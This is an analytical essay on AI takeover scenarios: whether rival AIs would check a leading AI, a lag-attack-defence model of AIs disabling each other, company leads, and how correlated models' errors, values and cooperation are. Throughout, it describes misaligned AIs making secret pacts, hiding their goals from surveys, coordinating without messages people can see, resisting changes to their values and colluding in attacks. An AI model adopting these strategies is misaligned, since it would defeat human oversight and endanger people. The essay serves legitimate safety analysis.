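Opposition fails in roughly four ways. The leader may outpace its rivals, as OpenBrain does with the other American companies. It may make a deal with them, as Agent-5 does with DeepCent-2. The same model may run everywhere, so apparent rivals are one agent. Or people may hand over power themselves, as the committee and both armies do in the race ending.

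These failures cause the disaster together. OpenBrain's lead would not have led to disaster if the committee had stopped Agent-4, and the pact between the two AIs would have been much less dangerous if they had controlled fewer weapons. People could prevent the race ending by blocking just one of its steps, but the AIs would then look for another way to take over. The 2026 scenario explores one alternative, in which people shut Agent-4 down and it gains power abroad instead.

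The scenarios also leave out some kinds of opposition. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 knows what Agent-5 is planning, but no one offers DeepCent-2 a reward for revealing the plan. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a misaligned AI might prefer 80% of the future from a deal with humanity to an equal split with other AIs. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor check that it was real. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought that people probably wouldn't make a large enough offer even if it could save them. Davidson was more hopeful, because people can use courts and contracts, while an AI that is plotting to break the law gives its partners little reason to trust it. The slowdown ending includes a payment to a misaligned AI, but by then people have a stronger AI on their side.

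### What a scenario can show

A detailed scenario can show that a series of events fits together, and writing one exposes steps that a summary leaves out. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny" and argues that most AI policy proposals look worse once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. Kokotajlo's challenge to Buterin was a test of this kind. In his essay, Buterin had similarly exposed a missing step in *AI 2027* by asking what everyone else was doing.

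The details that make a story vivid also make it less probable. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole plot has an 11% chance. Its ending may be more likely than that, because other plots may also lead to it. An estimate for the ending would have to include all of those plots, as well as the ones in which people keep control.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and on comments from over 100 readers. It describes its forecast as much less certain after 2026, and its online edition says that progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

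The lead writer on the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario thought the treaty between the AIs might well break down, but he had it hold in large part because that branch was easier to work out. He tried two endings without the secret bargain, ran into problems with both, and returned to Consensus-1. He doesn't know whether this reflects something real or a lack of imagination. Four of the six rows in the table come from his organisation, so the frequency of deals between AIs in these stories is weak evidence that such deals are likely.

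The year in the title was the single most likely date for superhuman AI according to Kokotajlo's team, whose median estimates were somewhat later. By September 2025 Kokotajlo's own median had moved to 2029. He and Buterin agree that a later date would help defenders by giving them longer to prepare. In 2026 he admitted that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

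*AI 2027* had never recommended that ending, and Kokotajlo called it a "terrifying path" in his interview with Rodriguez. He worried that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. He already hoped that early regulation could spread the takeoff far beyond a couple of major projects, an idea that became a central part of *AI 2040* ten months later.

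## How much of a lead is needed and how much of one exists

In the argument over *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wanted several companies to stay within three months of the leader, while Davidson thought a friendly AI six months behind might still be good enough. Whether a lead is long depends on how quickly the leader can use it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model on this comparison between the length of a lead and the time needed to use it, in the same draft paper as their thought experiment about one aligned AI in ten.

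### The lag-attack-defence model

The model has two AIs that seek power and can improve themselves. The one that gets there first tries to disable the other before it can protect itself. An attack means anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence ready, and a finished defence stops every attack. Four lengths of time describe the situation:

- lag, the delay between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's
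- takeoff time, from the moment an AI exists until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence
- attack time, which the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack
- defence time, which the second AI needs to plan and put up its defence

Start the clock when the first AI begins its takeoff. It can strike after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI is safe after lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. The first AI therefore wins if

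takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence,

which simplifies to

attack < lag + defence.

The second AI survives only if an attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag lets the leader win, so the model favours attackers.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a bell curve with an average and a standard deviation. Taking the unit to be days, their two examples work out as follows:

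| | Lag | Attack | Defence | Lag + defence − attack | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lag, quick attack | 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 57 ± 3.3 | Almost 100% |
| Short lag, slow attack | 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | −12 ± 4.4 | About 0.3% |

The first AI wins whenever the figure in the fifth column is above zero. In the second example, that would take a result 2.75 standard deviations from the average, which happens about three times in a thousand.

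The 0.3% depends heavily on how narrow the curves are. If each of the three times had a standard deviation of ten days, which still seems small for technologies that don't exist, the chance of a single winner would rise to about 24% in the second example and hardly change in the first.

A cruder way to estimate the chance of a single winner doesn't use curves. If either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, the first AI is certain to win. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might think it 92% likely that at least one of these conditions holds. The chance of a single winner is then at least 92%.

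### Why the length of takeoff drops out

In this model both AIs take equally long to complete takeoff, so takeoff time cancels out of the inequality, and it makes no difference whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that safety work might slow one of the AIs down. A follower might also be faster, because it can copy a design that works.

Suppose the first AI needs 100 days for its takeoff and another 30 for an attack, so it strikes on day 130. The second AI starts 60 days later and needs three days after its takeoff to prepare a defence. If its takeoff also lasts 100 days, its defence is ready on day 163 and it loses. If its takeoff lasts only 50 days, its defence is ready on day 113 and it survives.

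In the model, the outcome depends only on who is ready first, however strong the attacker is, so Bostrom's argument that an accelerating takeoff widens the front-runner's lead does not apply. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter if a stronger attacker had better odds. The speed of takeoff can also matter indirectly, because an AI that is already superintelligent when its takeoff ends will need less time to attack or defend.

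### More than one defender

An AI that wants to be the only one left has to beat every rival. If it has an 80% chance against each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Against ten, it is about 11%. But if all five rivals shared the same weakness, its chance of beating them all could stay at 80%. The attacker also has to divide its resources among its targets, which makes each attack slower.

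An AI that has time to win may still choose not to attack. In a later version of the model, the AIs weigh the possible gains and losses before they act. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless it would lose a great deal by failing. This result depends on their assumption that the AIs can't bargain, and it would be weaker for an AI that is fairly content with peace.

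The model describes AIs defeating other AIs, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against applying it to a conflict with humanity, because people have no takeoff or lag in the relevant sense. They also took their idea of attack and defence from computer security, where a single break-in might destroy an AI and a single repair might protect it permanently. They expect disempowering humanity to look more like a conventional war. An AI that had disabled all its rivals in a week could still have to fight such a war, and people could lose one even if no AI ever disabled another.

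### What a few months are worth

In the model, a three-month lead gives the same advantage in any year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks that advantage is about to grow. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), she argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years, which has kept their models fairly interchangeable. Once AI greatly speeds up AI research, she argues, the same few months will contain much more progress. She sees a good chance that a company with such a lead would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. If that company were Anthropic, the police and the army might have to rely on its model, Claude, for protection against Claude itself.

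If two developers follow the same path, the leader's ability is 2 to the power of (lag ÷ doubling time) times the follower's:

| Lead | Ability doubles every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times | 64 times |

This seems to contradict Kokotajlo's correction of his 2019 post, in which he noted that a lead in calendar time shrinks when everybody speeds up, but the two claims are about different kinds of speed-up. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, with ability doubling every 3.6 months, and then a new AI research assistant goes on sale that lets both companies double their ability every month. The leader stays 1.8 times as able as the follower, but its lead shrinks to about 25 days. If instead the leader keeps the assistant to itself,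 and the follower has to build its own three months later, the lead stays at three months and the leader becomes eight times as able as the follower.

Cotra's argument therefore depends on companies keeping their best research tools to themselves. To counter this, she would require them to sell any model they use internally. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and outsiders would check both rules. She thinks that simply keeping several companies level would be difficult, and that a tighter race would leave them less time for safety work.

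### How fast ability is growing

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, some of which are based on only a few attempts or on none that succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time matters more for comparing two developers on the same tasks.

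A time horizon 1.8 times as long doesn't make a model 1.8 times as capable overall. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time a person needs to do it. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AIs than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A long horizon in programming is also weak evidence of how well a model would do in a fight.

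The length of task that models can complete may also grow more slowly on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-based estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had implied. If Naam's figures are the better guide, a three-month lead is worth less than the table suggests.

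The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because AI was doing AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

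In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become:

1. Capability depends on computing power as well as on algorithms. If better algorithms alone are to double the overall pace, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
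3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra says that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her condition from June, that AI enormously accelerates AI research, may therefore be starting to hold, at least at Anthropic. METR did not examine other companies in this study. If OpenAI and Google are speeding up in the same way a month or two later, Anthropic's lead in ability grows even though its lead in calendar time stays the same.

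### The gaps between released models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of science, coding, general knowledge and office work into one score. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, another Google model was at 60 and OpenAI had gained five points, which put it at about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile released Claude Fable 5.2, which leads with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*).

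The ranking also depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. When the leader changes with the test, no company has a clear lead in everything an attack or a defence might require.

Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a closed model on public sale first matched the open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier, because by this measure the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model,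 Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give similar results. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag of open models since January 2026 at four months. That equals 8 points on its own index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Assuming that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, it calculates that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. At METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long, which is the effect that Cotra describes.

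Public tests probably overstate the ability of open models, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones and eight to ten months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or hidden answers in October, the gap between the best closed and the best open model widened from 3 points to 12.

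These figures also roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* uses Mozilla's estimate this way, and Raschka's 93-day gap is also between a Chinese model and an American one. The true national gap could be smaller if a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps closed, or larger if private tests are more reliable. But the gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between the countries, since America's best open model is three months behind China's.

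In the lag-attack-defence model, a follower that is 93 days behind and needs three days to prepare its defence would survive any attack that takes more than 96 days. For two companies a month apart, the limit would be about 33 days. Today's gaps would therefore be decisive if an AI could disable its rivals in a week by hacking them, but would make little difference if it had to build factories and armies first, which Davidson thought would take years.

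### Computing power

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein account for computing power through its effects on lag, attack time and defence time, rather than as a separate term in their model. A leader with more chips can attack sooner, and a follower with few chips needs longer to defend itself.

Countries differ much more in computing power than in the scores of their best models. In the spring of 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Their list covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and companies have added a great deal since.

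Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in research. On that assumption, a country with equally good researchers but a fifth of its rival's computing power would make progress at about 45% of its rival's rate. Once the researchers are AIs that run on the same chips, the country also has only a fifth of the labour, and its rate falls to 20%. A shortage of chips could therefore turn a small lag into a growing one at about the time AI takes over AI research. Copying, spying and published results would work against this, as they do today.

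### Models that outsiders can't test

All of these gaps are between publicly available models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that these models are hard to control and that employees are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

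The gap between companies' public models depends on when they release them, which may be long after they train them. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while its competitor finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The competitor appears to be one month behind but is really seven months behind. The public gap can also overstate a lead, since a company that looks far behind may just be more cautious about releasing. If Anthropic and OpenAI did keep their best models in-house, public tests could show the rest of the world catching up while it was falling further behind.

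The hidden models also matter more than the public ones for Cotra's argument, because they are the ones that speed up a company's research. Outsiders can see little of this even when a company cooperates. METR's staff had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but the company removed from their report most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

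Secrecy might make an AI more cautious about attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an AI that knows it is six months ahead of or behind its rival, but not which. Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes ten. If the AI is ahead, its attack succeeds easily. If it is behind, its attack needs six months plus 30 days to beat a ten-day defence, so it will fail. An AI that thinks both cases equally likely has only a 50% chance of winning, and it must also fear that its rival will strike first. They conclude that such an AI has more reason to defend itself, and that this reason grows stronger with more rivals.

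That conclusion again depends on leaving out bargaining. In Fearon's account of war, hidden strength is one obstacle to a settlement, so the secrecy that discourages a surprise attack could also make peace harder to negotiate. An AI inside a leading company might in any case know more about its rivals than the public does, especially if it is good at hacking.

### A lead that nobody used

The United States had a far longer lead in nuclear weapons than any AI company has today. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. As late as 1948, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the American monopoly ended about four years sooner than expected.

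The United States never launched a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and it would have had to deliver them by aircraft across a huge country with a large army. In the model's terms, a decisive attack might have taken longer than the lag.

The years after 1949 are a better test. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union still had few ways to strike back at American cities. Pimpale reports that several senior officers favoured a preventive war in this period, but that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected to the number of dead, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

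Because Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage includes a willingness to use it, a weapon that would kill 99% of humanity could be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. Likewise, the same lead in AI could be harmless if one company held it, but decisive if it belonged to another company or to a misaligned AI that doesn't mind the casualties. Eisenhower's objection would also be weaker against an attack that killed nobody, such as one that disabled a rival's computers. Restraint over nuclear weapons is therefore a poor guide to what even a decent government would do if it could win without killing anyone.

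The side that is behind may also act first, as Foresight warned. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 national security paper that Pimpale cites, makes a version of this argument in which the target is the rival's AI projects, which are currently easy to sabotage by hacking or physical attack. A government considering such an attack would have to judge the danger from public test scores and whatever its spies could learn about unreleased models.

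## How independent AIs from different developers are

A rival AI one month behind the leader can restrain it, unless both go wrong in the same way. AI companies train their models on much the same text, so ten companies could easily all make the same mistake. Whether this would make people less safe depends on what they need the ten AIs to do.

### When it helps to be alike

Independence helps if one aligned AI is enough to protect people. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one of ten AIs is aligned is 65% if they are independent, but only 10% if they are either all aligned or all misaligned.

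Now suppose developers are much better at alignment, so that each AI has a 90% chance of being safe, but a single unsafe one is enough to cause a disaster. If ten AIs are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the ten are either all safe or all unsafe, that chance is 90%, so it is better in this case for the AIs to be alike.

People may also want AIs to check each other's work. The table adds a case in which ten AIs inspect a program and each has a 10% chance of missing a flaw. In the middle column, a coin toss decides whether all ten get the same result or each gets its result independently.

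| Question | Independent | Half and half | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 10% likely to be aligned. Is at least one aligned? | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Each is 90% likely to be safe. Are all ten safe? | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| Each is 10% likely to miss a flaw. Do all ten miss it? | One in ten billion | 5% | 10% |

Even a small correlation between the AIs makes it much more likely that they all miss the flaw. If each of the ten AIs misses it 10% of the time, and they are bound to succeed or fail together in just 1% of cases, all ten miss it about once in a thousand times. That is ten million times as often as if they were fully independent.

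AIs can be similar in their mistakes, their goals or their willingness to act together, and evidence of one similarity is not evidence of another. Students who learn the same wrong date from a textbook don't have a common purpose as a result. If two AIs each want to rule the world, their shared ambition makes them enemies.

### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted only the questions both got wrong, since any two good models will agree on many right answers. The first set had four choices per question, so two models guessing among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. The 71 models tested on it gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On the second set, which had up to ten choices, 349 models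 matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

Having different developers made surprisingly little difference. On the first set, two models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models about five points more often. This fits Thane Ruthenis's idea that good reasoners think alike, although he was writing about superintelligences.

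An AI checker is less reliable when it shares mistakes with the model it checks. When Kim and colleagues had one model mark the others' answers, it marked as correct any wrong answer it would have given itself. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer.

They also simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. But some of this agreement is desirable, because a weak applicant should rank low on every list.

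Nikhil Garg, who worked on the multiple-choice results, helped raise a similar objection to them. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models with nothing in common may still choose the same one. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two sources with a statistical model that estimates each AI's ability and the difficulty of each answer choice. Much of the unexplained agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned into slight disagreement.

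This did not settle the matter, because the estimates of difficulty come from the AIs' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, because the method treated any mistake they all made as a sign of a hard question. When other companies' models were added, OpenAI's models looked related again. The researchers concluded that some real similarity remains among 451 mostly open models, because the models grouped by developer. They could not tell whether any remains among the 72 models in the other source, which include the GPT and Claude families.

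People who rely on AIs to check each other should still worry about the raw agreement. If ten AIs all miss a flaw, it gets through whether they missed it because it is hard to see or because they learned the same bad habit. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since using more varied AIs would help against shared habits but much less against difficulty. Variety does seem to help somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ranked pairs of models by an estimate of how differently they produce their answers. Across ten benchmarks, shared failure was about half as strong in the most varied fifth of pairs as in the least varied fifth.

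Extra copies of one model add very little independent information. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies that bet on the answers to 50 questions were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Models from different companies may not be very independent of one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By the usual formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so these three are equivalent to about 1.2.

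That figure makes the models look more alike than they are, because error here means the forecast minus the outcome. If two perfect forecasters each give a 70% chance to an event with a true 70% chance, their errors are identical whether or not it happens. Similarly, an election upset surprises forecasters even if they reached their views separately.

### The same answer when any answer would do

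The difficulty of a question can't explain why models agree when the question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that nearly all the responses fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". It concluded that models from different developers produce strikingly similar text.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the original study's similarity test was too easy to pass. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above the threshold, partly because answers to one prompt share a topic and a format. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. A new test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI found many small groups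 of metaphors instead of two big ones, but 80.5% of the answers still compared time to a river.

A simpler experiment doesn't use similarity scores. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and flowers, eight times per category. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time for a tool. When they could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

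Psychologists have collected people's first answers for 20 of these categories. On average, the most popular answer accounted for 69% of the models' replies but only 36% of people's. The people were mostly American students around 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

This kind of likeness could help AIs coordinate without communicating. If two models from different companies had to name the same tree, both would choose oak about 90% of the time, compared with about 10% for two of the students. AIs that can guess each other's choices this often might settle on a signal or a date without leaving messages for people to find. This makes Ruthenis's argument that AIs could conspire without discussing it a little more plausible, but only as an account of how they would do it, because being able to guess what a partner will do doesn't give an AI a reason to want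 one.

Parikh also found signs that developers have some control over this similarity. In three families of open models whose developers published intermediate versions, the models moved most towards the common answers when developers trained the raw model on examples of good replies. In the largest of these models, the share of answers matching the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% at that stage. Of two DeepSeek models built from the same base, one was fairly conventional and the other was the third most unusual of the 105 models.

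### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, which could make AIs alike in less visible ways. Cloud and colleagues discovered one such way in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

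Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly requires the teacher and the student to share a base model, the model a developer starts from before further training. If so, a hidden flaw could spread through one company's models, or through everything built on one open model, without reaching a competitor that trained its own base model.

Later experiments have mostly supported this, with exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving version of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The student built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent, up from none before training. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences for particular trees and colours passed between small models that differed in their data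 and design.

Skills may transfer less readily than preferences between models from different developers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher model that had learned to count letters. A student with the same base model improved from about 27% accuracy to as much as 60% by training on the teacher's answers to other questions. A student from another developer stayed at just under 10%, even though direct training could raise it to 81%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect relies partly on internal features that differ between models, which may explain the result.

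The exceptions may matter more when models train on ordinary writing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which a teacher model influenced students from other model families more readily through natural language than through numbers. Companies that train models on each other's chatbot replies are using natural language.

The number of developers is a poor measure of how many independent AIs there are, because many companies build their products on a few open base models. Suppose ten AIs descend from three independent base models, and AIs with the same base are either all aligned or all misaligned. If each base has a 10% chance of leading to aligned AIs, the chance of at least one aligned AI is 27%, compared with 65% if all ten AIs were independent. If each base has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten AIs are aligned is 73%, compared with 35% if they were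 independent.

### Shared preferences

Models from different companies also express similar preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose which event they would prefer from pairs of these descriptions, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each event. The more capable two models were, the more similar their values were. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text.

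What the models agree on matters more than how closely they agree. More capable models more strongly opposed gaining power by force, which is reassuring if sincere. They were also more opposed to having their values changed, and that opposition would make mistakes harder to correct. GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. If every leading AI shared this last preference, people would have good reason to fear an alliance among AIs.

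Recent surveys also find similarities between models from different developers. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* has current models from five developers choose between prominent people, companies and countries, and Parikh reports that the models rank these almost identically. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested 14 models working as agents. Four of them, from three developers, ranked a set of moral concerns in the same order, with loyalty first.

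Clinical decisions are an exception. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) inferred models' values from their choices in clinical cases and found no evidence that the models varied less than a panel of physicians. Perhaps companies train their models to give the same respectable answers to familiar moral questions, but leave more to chance where no standard answer exists.

The goals that matter most for takeover are hard to measure with any of these tests. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten leading models made nearly identical value choices across 3,000 dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99, but the values the models declared were only weakly related to the values behind their choices. A misaligned AI that hides its goals would try to answer like other models, so two AIs could pass the same survey while one secretly wants to make staples and the other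 wants to make paperclips. Their similar answers would not help predict whether they would fight, make a deal or report each other.

AIs might also favour each other without any plan. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions of the same product or scientific paper, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the AI-written description. Laurito's team worried that AI buyers and managers would come to discriminate against people in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the results and found that the models had no detectable extra preference for their own writing.

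A shared preference of this kind could push human sellers out of a market run by AIs from many companies, much as in gradual disempowerment scenarios. But it is poor evidence of loyalty between AIs, because a model may choose a smooth product description without detecting that an AI wrote it, and it sacrifices nothing to help that AI.

### Games between models

Games come closer to showing how AIs would treat each other, because a player can gain by betraying the other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly in games that reward coordination or strategic reasoning, but differed widely in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus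 4.6.

Which developer made a model predicted how much it cooperated better than its size or reasoning ability did, which counts against the idea that AIs will act alike simply because they reason equally well. The four leading Anthropic models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. But the rate among OpenAI's smaller models fell from about 50% to 1.5% over several releases, while Google's rose from about 8% to 57%. A model could therefore be badly wrong if it predicted how another developer's model would act from the record of that model's predecessor.

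The final round of each game is especially relevant to a takeover plot, because a player that betrays its partner then faces no retaliation in a later round. In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth. If two models that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro conspired, either might betray the other once it thought the plot was nearly over.

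Affonso did not test many combinations of leading models. Sixteen models, mostly small ones, played each other. The nine most capable played only against simple fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, and played once per combination of game and strategy. The games also had no human victims, and a model that cooperates because it values fairness might well refuse to join a plot against people. A model that betrays its partners might be willing to join, but the others might be unable to trust it.

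Evidence that AIs will break rules together is more worrying, even where the stakes are small. Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that collusion between AI agents can outlast the reward that started it and return after a model from another developer replaces one of the partners. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real attack that many agents coordinated in the summer of 2026 without being told to, but all of the agents came from OpenAI.

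## Whether defenders using AI can keep up with attackers

If AIs ever attacked people together, the outcome would depend heavily on the means of attack. A company can fix a program in days, but a new vaccine takes months, and hackers can't reach a tank with no internet connection. The offence-defence balance therefore differs between fields, and it can change within a field as both sides put in more effort.

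### Why more effort can help attackers first

People who study war often treat the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. On that assumption, if $3 million spent on attack overcomes $1 million spent on defence, then $6 million should overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argued that the ratio can shift as both budgets grow. One of their two main examples is the search for software flaws.

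Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and a defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which on average is

A × (N − D) / N.

For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

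When attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, the attackers benefit at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. The defenders benefit later, once they have found nearly all of them. Better AI tools act like extra effort on both sides, so they could make software less safe before they make it safer.

The model assumes that the two searches are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. AIs from different companies often give the same answers. This makes them worse at checking each other's work, but it would help defenders find the flaws that attackers find.

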